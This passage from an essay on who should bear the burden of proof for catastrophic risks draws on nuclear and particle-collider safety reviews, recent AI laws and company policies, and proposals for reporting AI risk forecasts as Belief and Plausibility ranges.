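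Even the physicists were less certain than the story suggests. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the test, and concluded that a runaway reaction was very unlikely. But they also wrote that the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which made more work "highly desirable". In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo exploded with the force of 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the expected 6 million or so, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

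### Collider reviews and mistaken safety arguments

Physicists who reviewed particle colliders had much better evidence. Before a collider started up on Long Island in 2000, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. The reviewers pointed out that the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic ray strikes at comparable energies. Those collisions form a reference class with a vast number of cases and nearly the same physical mechanism.

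In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent noted that one team's main bound on the probability of disaster was 1 in 50 million, which allowed up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. A more cautious bound from another team allowed 60,000. The reviewers had strong theoretical reasons for thinking the true risk was far lower, but Kent showed that a probability can seem negligible and still be too high for an experiment with modest benefits.

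The cosmic-ray argument also had a gap. When a cosmic ray hits the Earth, anything it creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light and might pass through. Two opposing beams could make a slower object, which the Earth's gravity might hold. Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started in 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano studied this problem for tiny black holes. They looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. These stars have lasted far too long for dangerous black holes of this kind to be possible.

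This collider was the main case in *Probing the Improbable*, by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg. If a review puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw that would make the risk 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about one in a million. A second argument, equally likely to be flawed but only for unrelated reasons, would lower it to about two in a billion, so it mattered that the physicists could cite both theory and evidence from old stars. An AI developer who submits a safety case has to allow for the same kind of error, and because the science is younger, the chance of a flaw is surely well above 1 in 1,000.

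The dispute over colliders also reached the courts. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a German citizen who wanted her government to act against the experiments near Geneva. The court held that she had to give a coherent account of how the disaster could happen, and that general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough, however large the feared damage. Although the laboratory had taken on the task of showing that its machine was safe, an opponent who wanted a judge to intervene still had to support her own claim.

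### Where recent laws and companies have put the burden

Lawmakers have mostly asked AI developers to disclose their safety practices, without requiring proof of safety. *Safety Cases* mentions a 2024 California bill that called for a "positive safety determination" excluding hazardous capabilities. The governor vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. They don't need permission to release a model, and the state has to prove any violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, takes a similar approach.

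The European Union's AI Act goes further and presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer who disagrees has to supply the arguments. Since August 2025, developers of such models have also had to assess and reduce the risks. Those who sign the voluntary code that accompanies the Act commit to justifying, before release, their judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers therefore carry much of the burden of proof, but they also propose what counts as acceptable, and they can release a model without official approval, whereas a new drug needs approval from the FDA.

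Companies have sometimes accepted a heavier burden of proof than the law required. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for weapons. It hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but said it couldn't rule this out. This follows the emergency-room approach of taking precautions until a serious danger is ruled out, and it was practical because the protections interfered with very few users.

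A pause costs a company far more. In February 2026, Semafor reported, Anthropic eased its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The threshold rule suggests why such pledges are hard to keep. A company that stops alone bears the full cost but removes only a small share of the risk if its rivals carry on, so the probability of catastrophe would have to be very high to justify pausing alone. If all the leading companies stopped together, each would bear about the same cost, and the share of risk removed could be many times larger. A pledge that depends on what competitors do may therefore be reasonable, though it leaves nobody with the burden if every company waits for the others.

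### Ranges instead of single probabilities

All of these rules are easier to apply if forecasters report how much they don't know. *We're all going to die?* uses the economists' distinction between risk, where past cases supply the odds, and uncertainty, where no such cases exist. It classes threats to human existence as uncertainty and treats percentages for them as statements of personal confidence. One response is to forecast smaller harms as well. Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters killing anywhere from 1,000 people to a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest disasters below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses within a few years, and the results may reveal something about the forecasts of larger ones.

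*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. In Lohn's example, a die has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. Belief in a star is the share of faces known to have one, 1/6. Plausibility is the share that the evidence against a star leaves open, which is 4/6 because two faces are known to be blank. The gap between the two numbers is ignorance. Someone who had to state a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the visible faces, but that figure wouldn't show that half the die was hidden.

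A 25% forecast of catastrophe could also hide how much evidence the forecaster has. One forecaster might have enough evidence to assign 25% to catastrophe, 75% to safety and nothing to ignorance. Another might assign 0.1% to catastrophe, 0.3% to safety and 99.6% to ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, so both forecasters come out at 25%. The sceptics and the concerned group could even have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence of safety they think they have. Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side as well as asking for a probability.

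The extra questions take little effort and are worth asking, but the method needs care. If the second forecaster split her ignorance equally between the two outcomes instead of setting it aside, her probability would double to about 50%. Combining experts' judgments is also difficult. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if they are ignorant about the rest, but 3% or 4%, depending on the formula, if they are certain of safety for the rest. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that people have had more practice at estimating probabilities.

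A range also doesn't remove the need to allocate the burden of proof. Suppose a precaution is worth taking above a threshold of 1%, and the best available assessment is the second forecaster's, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. A regulator who must show that AI is dangerous would need Belief to be above 1%, while a developer who must show that AI is safe would need Plausibility to be below 1%, so neither could meet the burden. Better tests could raise Belief or lower Plausibility, but until one of them crosses the threshold, whichever side has the burden loses.
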